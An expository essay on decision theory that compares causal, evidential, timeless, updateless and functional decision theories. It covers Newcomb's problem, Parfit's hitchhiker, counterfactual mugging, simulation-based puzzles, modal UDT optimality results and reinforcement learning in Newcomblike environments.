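Very little contamination is needed to make honesty pay. Let r₁ be the chance of rescue for a traveler who will pay $100, and r₂ the chance for one who will not. If survival is worth $1,000,000, it is better to be the kind of traveler who pays when

(r₁ − r₂) × $1,000,000 > r₁ × $100

A difference of one in ten thousand between the two chances is always enough, because r₁ is at most 1.

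But contamination weakens Yudkowsky's other argument. He defended Newcomb's problem as fair because it treats everyone who makes the same choice alike, and real drivers do not. Suppose a driver rescues travelers at these rates:

| | Will pay | Will not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Honest face | 90% | 60% |
| Shifty face | 50% | 20% |

A cheat who looks honest does better than an honest person who looks shifty, so simply counting who gets home is a bad test of how well people choose. It is fairer to compare people with the same kind of face. Among them, being someone who will pay raises the chance of rescue by 30 percentage points. The definition of decision-determined problems can allow for a person's face as a background fact, just as it can for a gene.

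Self-deception is harder to allow for. A traveler who sincerely expects to pay and then changes his mind has the same chance of rescue as an honest traveler, and keeps the $100. His success depends on how he forms beliefs about himself, which is part of how he reasons. Yudkowsky admits that someone facing Parfit's problem might wish to be able to deceive himself this way. He replies that if people could do so at will, a wise driver would ignore what they believed about themselves and look for other signs. That may be right, but until drivers do this, the self-deceiving traveler does better than one who makes Gloria's choice.

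Schwarz offers another explanation of why trustworthy agents do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his 2018 review of Yudkowsky and Soares, he suggests that anyone designing a successful agent for a world like ours should give it CDT and better preferences. A proud agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay him can refuse without a new decision theory, and blackmailers will leave him alone if they know what he is like. Similarly, a traveler who cares more about keeping his word than about $100 will pay when he gets home, so an observant driver will rescue him. This explains much of what people do, and evolution may have worked this way. It does not help an agent who cares only about money, and Schwarz accepts that such an agent might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. His own agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he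 thinks almost never arises in practice.

### Equal opportunity

Wells still accepts an argument from success when the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and people may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who buy it lose $2,000. Everyone faces the same odds, so this difference shows who chooses well.

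He then adds a predictor and a light, in a problem he calls Newcomb Coin Toss. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it and sets the light:

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | Light on | On or off by coin toss |
| Box holds the invoice | On or off by coin toss | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Assume that the predictor is always right. If the light is on, EDT gives these values:

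Buy: $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000

Take for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667

Buying looks better because the light is never on when the predictor expects a purchase and the box holds the invoice. If the light is off, the values are:

Buy: 1/3 × $6,000 − 2/3 × $4,000 − $3,000 ≈ −$3,667

Take for free: −$4,000

An EDT agent that looks will therefore buy the box whatever it sees, and will lose $2,000 on average. It foresees this, so it pays the $2,000 fee not to look and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. Unequal treatment can't explain the gap, because the same coin filled the box for both agents. Wells concludes that the argument from riches is sound here and counts against EDT.

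It does not count against Gloria. No disposition affects how the coin lands, so every agent averages $1,000, minus $3,000 times its chance of buying, and minus $2,000 if it pays the fee. If Gloria compares complete plans, she too will look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000.

But Wells's principle could never count against CDT. Wells treats opportunities as equal when the circumstances that acts cannot influence, such as the contents of a box, are equally common for every agent. This requirement in effect admits only action-determined problems, with an allowance for background facts, and on those no agent does better on average than a CDT agent who knows how the problem works.

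The requirement also seems too strict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller has two boxes and puts $3 in each one she expects the buyer not to choose. A CDT buyer loses money on average, while someone who declines keeps his dollar. Their opportunities differ, because the seller fills both boxes for a person she expects to decline, but this doesn't explain the buyer's loss, because he too could have declined. Rachel can say that $1,000 was the most she could get, whereas three times out of four the box this buyer didn't choose had $3 in it. A causal theorist can still argue that the purchase looked worthwhile in advance, but cannot excuse the loss by saying that the buyer had worse options.

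### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz doubts that functional decision theory outperforms CDT, because the comparison depends on how one measures success. One can compare agents in the same situation, or one can also count how their dispositions affect which situations they face. These measures give opposite results in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether box B is full or empty, but $799,000 less on average. In the comments on his review, Schwarz says that a more adequate test would compare the theories' results across many decision problems, however those problems came about. He adds that he cannot prove this to someone who prefers the overall average.

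The figures for chewing gum have the same pattern, since chewers do better within each genetic group but worse overall. Almost everyone agrees that the comparison within each group is the right one. The usual rule in medical research is to hold fixed whatever a treatment does not influence and let its effects vary. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a study that compared only patients with the same blood pressure would hide the benefit. The right comparison in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on what counts as the treatment. A study of acts should hold the contents of box B fixed, because an act does not affect them, while a study of dispositions should let them vary, because a disposition does. Neither an act nor a disposition affects the gene, so both kinds of study should hold it fixed.

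Greene uses a similar comparison to defend judging theories by their success. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a medicine, except that the decision theorist uses thought experiments. Each varies one thing and observes the effect. If the decision theorist varies acts, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If she varies the theories that agents use, theories that recommend one box tend to bring $1 million. Greene thinks the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is about which of these to vary. Since both experiments measure causal effects, he believes someone who shares the general outlook of causal decision theory can take one box.

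Greene puts a theory's results before its principles. He takes this approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without conferring and offered a prize if they matched. Picking at random would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better, though that answer is hard to derive from axioms of rational choice. Schelling thought that the best rule one could find was a rational rule, whatever its justification. Greene does not conclude that EDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate it, because EDT does badly when both boxes are transparent. He wants a theory that succeeds in Newcomb's problem and in other problems too.

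Many philosophers object that rationality depends on what an agent has reason to believe, whereas an experiment tests how things actually are. Greene replies that one can describe the agent's beliefs in full and then imagine a situation in which they are accurate, so that differences in success cannot come from ignorance. This reply is reasonable, but once the experiment varies which theory agents follow, a predictor who hates followers of Q also produces a measurable effect, and Q looks bad even though its advice is not at fault. Greene's demand for success across many cases makes one such predictor less important, but it doesn't settle which cases belong in the sample.

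MacAskill finds a related ambiguity in Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that their theory achieves the most utility, but he cannot tell whether they are assessing acts, characters or procedures for deciding. In chess, checkmate wins the game, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose. A standard for success can differ from the method for achieving it, so the best disposition may sometimes lead to an act that is not the best one available.

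His case Bomb is an extreme example of this separation. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she wrote a note explaining this. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because if that were the theory's output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb.

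If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, agents disposed to take the left box lose D/10²⁴ on average, while those disposed to take the right box lose $100. Always going left therefore loses less on average as long as D is below 10²⁶ dollars. But the agent in the story can see the bomb. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who is certain what each option will bring to choose the best one, and both CDT and EDT satisfy it by recommending that the agent pay the $100.

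In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent does not know what is in the closed box, so the principle does not apply. EDT satisfies the principle and still takes one box. Bomb is strong evidence against treating every observation as something the agent's choice might have changed, but much weaker evidence that decision-determined problems are unfair.

### Looking for a neutral definition

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory can win everywhere, since someone can always punish its followers. A LessWrong exchange titled *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* includes such a case, in which a government tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory, and the reply that one can invent a government like that for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on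 its behavior in the dilemma at hand. They have not found an intuitively fair problem where their theory loses to a rival, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

Schwarz thinks the ambiguous phrase "depends only on" obscures the whole dispute. If it means that the behavior is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do better. If it means that the outcome would change with the behavior, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He sees a reading on which functional decision theory does better in many fair problems, though not all, but he considers that reading tailored to the theory.

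His example Procreation shows that whether a problem counts as fair can depend on how fairness is defined. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Functional decision theory therefore recommends having children, which gives him a worse life than a CDT agent would have. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair because the outcome depends on the father's behavior, but outcomes that depend on Omega's forecast also depend on something other than the agent's behavior. The 2010 definition handles the case better because it requires that the agent definitely face the decision, and this man faces it only because his father chose as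 he did.

Any definition of this kind has a more general problem. It picks a feature that agents can settle by deciding, and covers all the problems in which nothing else about the agent affects the payoff. An agent who knows the payoffs and picks the best version of that feature will be unbeatable on those problems. That agent follows CDT if the feature is the act, and is Gloria if the feature is the decision-type. Each side can therefore define fairness so that its favorite wins, and the win follows from the definition alone.

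Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Gloria ties with the CDT agent on action-determined problems and beats it on the wider class, but a wider class isn't necessarily fairer. Adding problems that reward people for the theory they hold would widen it further, and neither side wants to include those. Both sides seem to agree that the result of a fair test should be up to the agent. They disagree about whether Omega's forecast is. Rachel would have received the million if she had been someone who would refuse the $1,000, but by Monday nothing she could do would put it in her account.

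Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theorists cannot easily exclude dispositions by saying that agents do not control them. In a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one act and its decision procedure can have only one output. A CDT agent still imagines performing other acts, just as a functional decision theorist imagines other outputs. If determinism makes control over outputs an illusion, it does the same to control over acts, so it is no reason to prefer CDT. But a causal theorist can point out that imagining a different act changes only what comes later, while imagining a different output also changes a forecast that Omega has already made.

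Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, concludes that the argument from riches ends in deadlock, and that a newer version by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not resolve it. That seems right for the choice between CDT and Gloria. On problems that both sides consider fair, such as Newcomb Coin Toss, CDT and Gloria tie, while EDT loses money. Yudkowsky says that a CDT agent will want to adopt a different procedure if it expects to face decision-contaminated problems and cares only about outcomes, but he does not claim to have proved CDT irrational.

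Yudkowsky and Soares say that if CDT were the correct theory, a parent might have to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter to keep her from ending up poorer. Rachel could accept this. She would want her daughter to be the kind of person who refuses the $1,000, for the same reason that she would want her to have blue eyes in Bluecomb. But her daughter could learn a way of choosing from a textbook, which is not true of eye color.

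## Problems beyond the reach of timeless decision theory

In a decision-determined problem, the payoff may depend only on choices the agent definitely faces. In some well-known puzzles, it also depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. In others, it depends on what a follower of timeless decision theory (TDT) would do, no matter who is choosing. TDT agents can do worse than their rivals in both kinds of puzzle.

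### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known puzzle about a situation that never arises comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. Omega is honest and can work out what the agent would have done. The agent hears about all this only when the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the money. (A comment on the post points to an earlier version by someone named Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.)

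Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never repeat the offer, nothing else depends on the answer, and the agent had no chance to bind itself beforehand. So after tails, paying simply loses $100. Before the toss, though, being the kind of agent who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being the kind who refuses is worth nothing.

A TDT agent refuses. It first updates on what it has seen, and then compares the possible outputs of its computation. Its output determines Omega's forecast, as in Newcomb's problem, but here the forecast affects the payoff only if the coin landed heads. If h is the agent's probability for heads, paying is worth

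h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

which is positive when h is above 1/101. Before the toss h is one half, but once Omega has announced tails it is zero. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent has not seen inside box B when it chooses, so updating does not rule out the outcome it hopes for.

Omega might make its forecast by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) then has a reason to pay, if it cares about the real agent's money and thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues' argument about Newcomb's problem works the same way. But Nesov only requires that Omega can work out what the agent would do, which it might do without simulating anyone.

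LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) as refusing to pay, but says TDT's answer "seems undefined". It adds that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the problem keeps coming up, because paying now improves the agent's chance of $10,000 next time. That benefit is causal, and the entry notes that CDT seems to recommend paying too. In Nesov's one-off case, a TDT agent pays only if it still treats heads as possible when it compares its outputs. TDT has no rule requiring the agent to count a possibility it knows to be false.

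People who favor paying ask the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega would then have kept the $10,000, explaining that the agent would have refused to pay after tails, and the agent would have wished to be different. A commenter on Nesov's post gives a more familiar example. Two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and your neighbor Bob spends $100 on one of them for you while you are out. He picks the losing ticket and asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the cases differ because Bob spent money on your behalf and will still be your neighbor, while Omega spent nothing and will never return.

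A symmetric version of the puzzle removes the element of luck. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays both ways always gains $9,900, and one who refuses both ways gains nothing. A TDT agent may well pay. If it reasons the same way about heads and tails, one computation produces both answers, so its output after tails also determines what it would have done after heads. Nesov's version has the same link, but the money is paid only in a branch the agent has ruled out.

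Another commenter objects that there could just as easily be a No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise face Omega's coin toss. With Nesov's stakes, the two dispositions are worth:

Pay Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950

Refuse Omega: p × $10,000

Paying is better if p is below about 0.33. One can reply that the agent should weigh Omega and No-mega by how likely each was beforehand, and that it had no particular reason to expect No-mega. The advice to pay therefore depends on beliefs about which predictors are likely to exist, and the agent may have little evidence about that. It is weaker to reply that only Omega has actually appeared, because the argument for paying already requires the agent to act as if it had not seen the coin.

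### When both boxes are visible

Gibbard and Harper used a similar case in 1978 to attack the argument from riches. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the subject opens the closed box first and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Out of a million subjects, ten thousand have found a million dollars inside. All but a hundred of them left the $1,000 behind, saying that they would not be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it. Gibbard and Harper think this is irrational by either theory's standard. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, and so does EDT, because the subject already knows the million is there. Yet the people who leave the $1,000 tend to get rich. If their wealth does not justify that choice, it is hard to see why wealth should justify taking one box in the ordinary problem.

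Yudkowsky quotes the passage in his manuscript. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent, which is equivalent. Schwarz points out that an agent following EDT then takes both boxes, whereas someone who reasons about what it would have been best to commit to still takes one. The case therefore distinguishes two reasons for taking one box that give the same advice when box B is closed.

In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky accepted that one can see how to do best with transparent boxes. But he placed the problem, along with Parfit's hitchhiker, outside the class of problems that TDT covers and in the wider class that updateless decision theory covers. He can therefore answer Gibbard and Harper without agreeing that leaving the $1,000 is absurd, but he cannot count the problem among those on which he claims TDT is right.

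To see why the problem falls outside the class, we need to know exactly what Omega predicts. Suppose it fills box B if the agent would take only that box on finding it full. An agent's policy is its complete plan for what to do after each thing it might observe. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | What Omega does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
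| Take one box | Take one box | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | Leaves it empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, because Omega leaves the box empty. Omega is acting on a choice the agent never gets to make, which violates the requirement that the mechanism use only choices the agent definitely faces. Counterfactual mugging also violates this requirement, since Omega never asks for the $100 after heads.

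The exact rule also matters because Omega could not correctly predict the actual choice of an agent with the policy in the third row. The agent would take both boxes if Omega filled the box and only one if Omega left it empty, so either prediction would be wrong. Basing the prediction on a single hypothetical choice avoids this contradiction.

What a TDT agent does when it sees the million depends on how it combines the observation with the imagined change in its output. The following analysis is not Yudkowsky's. There are two natural ways to do it:

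- The agent imagines each output, but considers only worlds that match what it sees. The box is full in all of them, so taking both gives $1,001,000 and taking one gives $1,000,000. It takes both.
- The agent starts from the world it sees, imagines a different output, and then recalculates everything that depends on that output. If it imagines taking both boxes, Omega's forecast changes and the box becomes empty. Taking both gives $1,000 and taking one still gives $1,000,000, so it takes one.

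Under the second method, the agent imagines an empty box while looking at a full one. We do something similar whenever we ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently. In counterfactual mugging, the agent refuses to pay under either method, because the coin stays at tails whatever the agent outputs. It is therefore safer to say that TDT fails in counterfactual mugging, and that its answer with visible boxes depends on a detail of how one sets up the calculation.

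### Choosing a policy before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this uncertainty by not updating on the observation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes an AI's decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, S, and an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output Y. Instead of using X to infer which world it is in, the algorithm considers every world it initially thought possible and works out what would happen in each if S responded to X with Y.

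In counterfactual mugging, X is Omega's announcement and request. Paying in response to X costs $100 if the coin lands tails and brings $10,000 if it lands heads. The updateless agent gives both possibilities their original weight of one half, so it pays.

Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, which can fail when several copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose Omega makes two copies of an agent, tells one it is number 1 and the other it is number 2, and rewards both if one says "A" and the other says "B". If each copy considers only its own response, it has no reason to prefer either letter, and both may settle on "A". Dai fixed this in a revision, UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, such as "say A if numbered 1 and B if numbered 2". The preferred form of functional decision theory also chooses among policies.

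If π is a policy and P_π(o) is the chance of outcome o under that policy, calculated before any observation, UDT 1.1 picks the policy with the highest

W(π) = Σ u(o) · P_π(o)

The formula is the same as Gloria's, with a policy in place of a single choice. The proof that no agent can do better than her extends to every problem whose payoff depends only on the agent's policy. These include all decision-determined problems, plus counterfactual mugging and the version of Newcomb's problem with visible boxes.

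But the average covers every outcome that could have happened. After tails, an agent who refuses to pay is $100 richer than an updateless agent, who pays, and both know this when they choose. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, both should keep the money.

In *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), Daniel Hintze argued that TDT dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT. One theory dominates another if it does well wherever the other does and also on some problems where the other does badly. According to Timelines Wiki, his test cases included Parfit's hitchhiker and a problem called the curious benefactor, which may be counterfactual mugging under another name. Hintze measures how well a theory does by its expected utility before the problem begins. On that measure, paying is worth $4,950 in counterfactual mugging, and TDT loses because it refuses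 to pay. Someone who compared agents only after the coin had landed tails would put TDT ahead of UDT, so the ranking depends on accepting Hintze's measure.

An agent also may not want to choose its whole policy in advance. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a trade-off. An agent that lets its future actions depend on new information can make use of that information, but others can exploit the fact that it will respond. An updateless agent must use only its initial beliefs to decide which information to respond to. If those beliefs are poor, it may commit to ignoring information it badly needs.

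*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists as an open problem how to handle indexical values, such as caring about what happens to oneself in particular. UDT's way of assigning utility leaves these out. This matters in counterfactual mugging, where the agent gives up $100 to benefit whoever would be in its position if the coin had landed heads. If the agent cares only about the person now holding the money, the expected gain of $4,950 gives it no reason to pay.

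*Coherent Care* argues against reconciling the theories by saying that they answer different questions, with UDT recommending a policy and the theories that update recommending an act once the evidence is in. It holds that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, so it is a mistake to treat a decision problem as a single moment of choice. On this view, an agent asked to pay after tails should see its answer as part of a larger pattern. A causal theorist can agree that a person's decisions should fit together and still ask why they must fit with a decision in a world that does not exist.

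Yudkowsky suspected that someone could blackmail a UDT agent because the agent assumes that the blackmailer's strategy is fixed, although other contributors disputed this. He expected the eventual theory to look more like TDT extended to the problems UDT handles than like a repaired UDT.

### Problems that simulate a TDT agent

Choosing policies does not help with a puzzle from drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), another LessWrong post. Omega again offers an open box A containing $1,000 and a closed box B. It has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and it put $1,000,000 in box B if that agent took only box B. Omega uses this simulation for everyone, whatever theory they follow, instead of predicting their own choice.

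A TDT agent knows that its own computation produced the simulated agent's choice. If it takes both boxes, so did the simulation, and box B is empty. It therefore takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can work this out and conclude that box B is full. Its choice doesn't affect the simulation, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can do the same if it is sure what the simulation chose.

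This looks unfair to TDT, but Omega is not like the predictor who hates the followers of one theory. The boxes have the same contents for everyone, and anyone who takes both gets the extra $1,000. Whether one map from choices to payoffs covers all agents depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that the simulated agent took one box, there is a single map:

f(one box) = $1,000,000

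f(two boxes) = $1,001,000

Everyone who has actually made either choice has received the payoff on this list, so the problem is algorithm-invariant in that sense. But a TDT agent can't use the list to choose. If it were to take both boxes, the simulated agent would have done so too, and the list would have been different. For the TDT agent the map is:

f(one box) = $1,000,000

f(two boxes) = $1,000

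For a CDT agent, the simulated choice is a background fact, and the problem is action-determined once we allow for such facts, but a TDT agent faces Newcomb's problem. The same instructions to Omega therefore create different classes of problem for different agents. Gloria's optimality proof assumes a single map that stays the same whichever choice she considers, and no such map exists if Omega simulates Gloria.

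The case is similar to Fiona's game against her own copy, and applying the same remedy would mean comparing a TDT agent facing a simulated TDT agent with a CDT agent facing a simulated CDT agent. The TDT agent gets much more in this comparison. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so Omega leaves box B empty and the real CDT agent gets $1,000. A TDT agent facing the simulated CDT agent would also get $1,000, since it would see that the simulation was not running its computation. The original puzzle therefore gives every agent who differs from TDT an advantage over it, but replacing TDT with CDT in the puzzle does not give any agent an advantage over CDT.

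The post's other main puzzle does work against any theory. There are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times, found the box it was least likely to take, and put $1,000,000 there. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the simulated agent's chances of taking each box. A TDT agent has the same chances, so it finds the money with probability

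min(p₁, …, p₁₀)

which cannot be more than one tenth, because the ten numbers add up to 1. The best it can do is to choose at random, for an average of $100,000. Anyone else can work out that the ten boxes tied, take box 1, and get the full $1,000,000. Replace TDT with any other theory in the description and that theory's followers will be the ones who can't do better than one in ten.

One suggestion is for the agent to use a slightly different version of TDT. It could then recognize that its decisions need not match the simulation's, and take box 1 like everyone else. But Omega could simulate the new version instead, and an agent using that version would then fail. There would also be a cost in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a TDT agent cooperates if the same computation produces both players' choices. If agents using different versions of TDT could show that their choices were independent,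 they would cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and would do worse against one another.

Another reply is that agents are unlikely to meet such problems. *Problematic Problems for TDT* itself asks whether predictors are more likely to set Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where TDT does well, than puzzles built around TDT. People do often predict the person they are dealing with, and seldom have reason to simulate somebody else. But mixed populations can produce a similar effect without anyone intending it. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a group of mostly TDT or UDT agents and a few CDT agents, in which nobody can tell the types apart and random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

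With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Let c be the share of CDT agents, with the rest following TDT. If the TDT agents cooperate, the average payoffs are:

TDT agent: (1 − c) × 2

CDT agent: (1 − c) × 3 + c × 1

Each CDT agent gets exactly 1 more than each TDT agent, however many CDT agents there are. TDT agents should still cooperate if c is below one half, because if one of them defected because of this gap, they all would, and each would get 1, which is less than they get by cooperating. A TDT agent can't match the CDT agents by defecting, because defectors do better only while TDT agents cooperate.

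### What one can prove about the best agent

Benja Fallenstein, who worked with Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned these informal claims into theorems. She used provability logic, a formal language for statements about what a system of arithmetic can prove. Her agent, modal UDT, has a finite list of actions and a finite list of outcomes. For each outcome, from best to worst, it searches for a proof that some action would bring that outcome about. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, or a default action if it finds none.

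Fallenstein calls a problem extensional if agents who take the same action get the same outcome, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by algorithm-invariant. Her optimality result requires that arithmetic can prove the problem to be extensional. For any such problem, a version of modal UDT with strong enough axioms gets the best outcome that any agent could get. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

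- Let a be an action that leads to the best attainable outcome. A simple agent that always does a gets that outcome, and arithmetic with enough added axioms can prove this.
- Since the problem is provably extensional, the same axioms prove that modal UDT would get that outcome if it did a. Its search will therefore succeed.
- The search can't find a proof for anything better. If it did, the agent would act on it, and since the axioms are true, the agent would get more than the best attainable outcome.

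The added axioms are that arithmetic is consistent, that arithmetic with this axiom is also consistent, and so on. How many of them the agent needs depends on the problem, and Fallenstein also showed that no single agent of this kind is best on every extensional problem.

For any given agent, she constructs what she calls an evil problem. It offers two actions and gives the good outcome for whichever one that agent does not take. The outcome depends only on the action, so the problem is extensional, but the agent always gets the bad outcome. If modal UDT could prove that the left-hand action was good, it would take it, and the action would turn out to be bad. Its search for a proof therefore fails. A version of modal UDT with more axioms can prove that the first agent's search fails, predict its default action, and take the other. But the stronger agent has an evil problem of its own. This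 construction makes drnickbone's point without depending on intuitions about simulations.

The theorem does not cover predictors that respond to whether they can prove something about an agent. Gary Drescher proposed a problem of this sort on a private mailing list in April 2010, according to Timelines Wiki, and Vladimir Slepnev published it the following year. In this problem, "agent simulates predictor", the predictor has less computing power than the agent and fills box B only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation, learn the prediction, and treat it as fixed. It then takes both boxes, and if the predictor realizes that the agent reasons this way, it leaves box B empty. A simple program that always takes one box gets the million because it is easy to predict.

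Two agents might both take one box and still get different amounts if the predictor can understand only one of them. Such a problem is therefore not extensional, and by Yudkowsky's definition it is not decision-determined. He called such cases blurred, but thought there would be little point in complaining that the results are unfair if AI systems ever examine each other's source code.

### Policies in learning theory

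Machine learning agents can also fail to reach the best policy. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that learn the value of each action by trying it. In the usual models, what happens next depends on the current state and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the agent's policy, including the probabilities with which it picks each action. They prove that any policy such an agent settles on must be ratifiable, meaning it uses only actions that look best given that the agent has that policy.

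The version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills box B with probability q, the agent's own chance of taking one box, shows what this can cost. The average rewards the agent observes are:

One box: q × $1,000,000

Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever q is, taking both boxes appears to be worth $1,000 more. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns $1,000 a round, while always taking one box would earn $1,000,000. The learner does badly because it only compares actions within its current policy, whereas Gloria would compare policies. Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists, but in some environments a learning agent will usually not settle on one.

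Other research concerns which policy-dependent problems an agent could handle at all. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, an agent considers a set of hypotheses and prepares for the worst of them. The hypotheses may depend on the agent's policy if they meet a condition called pseudocausality. Under this condition, if a second policy would have the agent act the same way in every situation it could meet under the first, then anything that could happen under the first policy must also count as possible under the second.

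This condition treats visible boxes and counterfactual mugging differently. With a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes whatever it sees always finds box B empty. An agent whose policy is to take one box if box B is full, but both if it is empty, would act the same way on seeing an empty box. The condition therefore requires the agent to allow for an empty box under this second policy too. In the worst case both policies earn $1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second, which leads to $1,000,000.

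If Omega makes mistakes, the difficulty goes away. Suppose it does the wrong thing 1% of the time. An agent that always takes both boxes will now sometimes see a full one, where the other policy would have it act differently, so the condition no longer ties the two policies together. They are worth:

One box if full, both if empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes always: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

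Counterfactual mugging does not depend on such mistakes, because an agent that would refuse to pay still has a 50% chance of being asked. Pseudocausality is therefore a weaker version of Yudkowsky's requirement: the agent only has to have some chance of facing the choice.

These boundaries depend on how one represents a problem. *CDT=EDT=UDT* considers what happens if every problem must be represented as a memoryless Cartesian environment, in which the agent is separate from its surroundings and acts only on its current observation. CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend the same thing in problems described this way. The disagreement is then about whether the description leaves out something that mattered, such as what the agent already knew when Omega asked it for $100.
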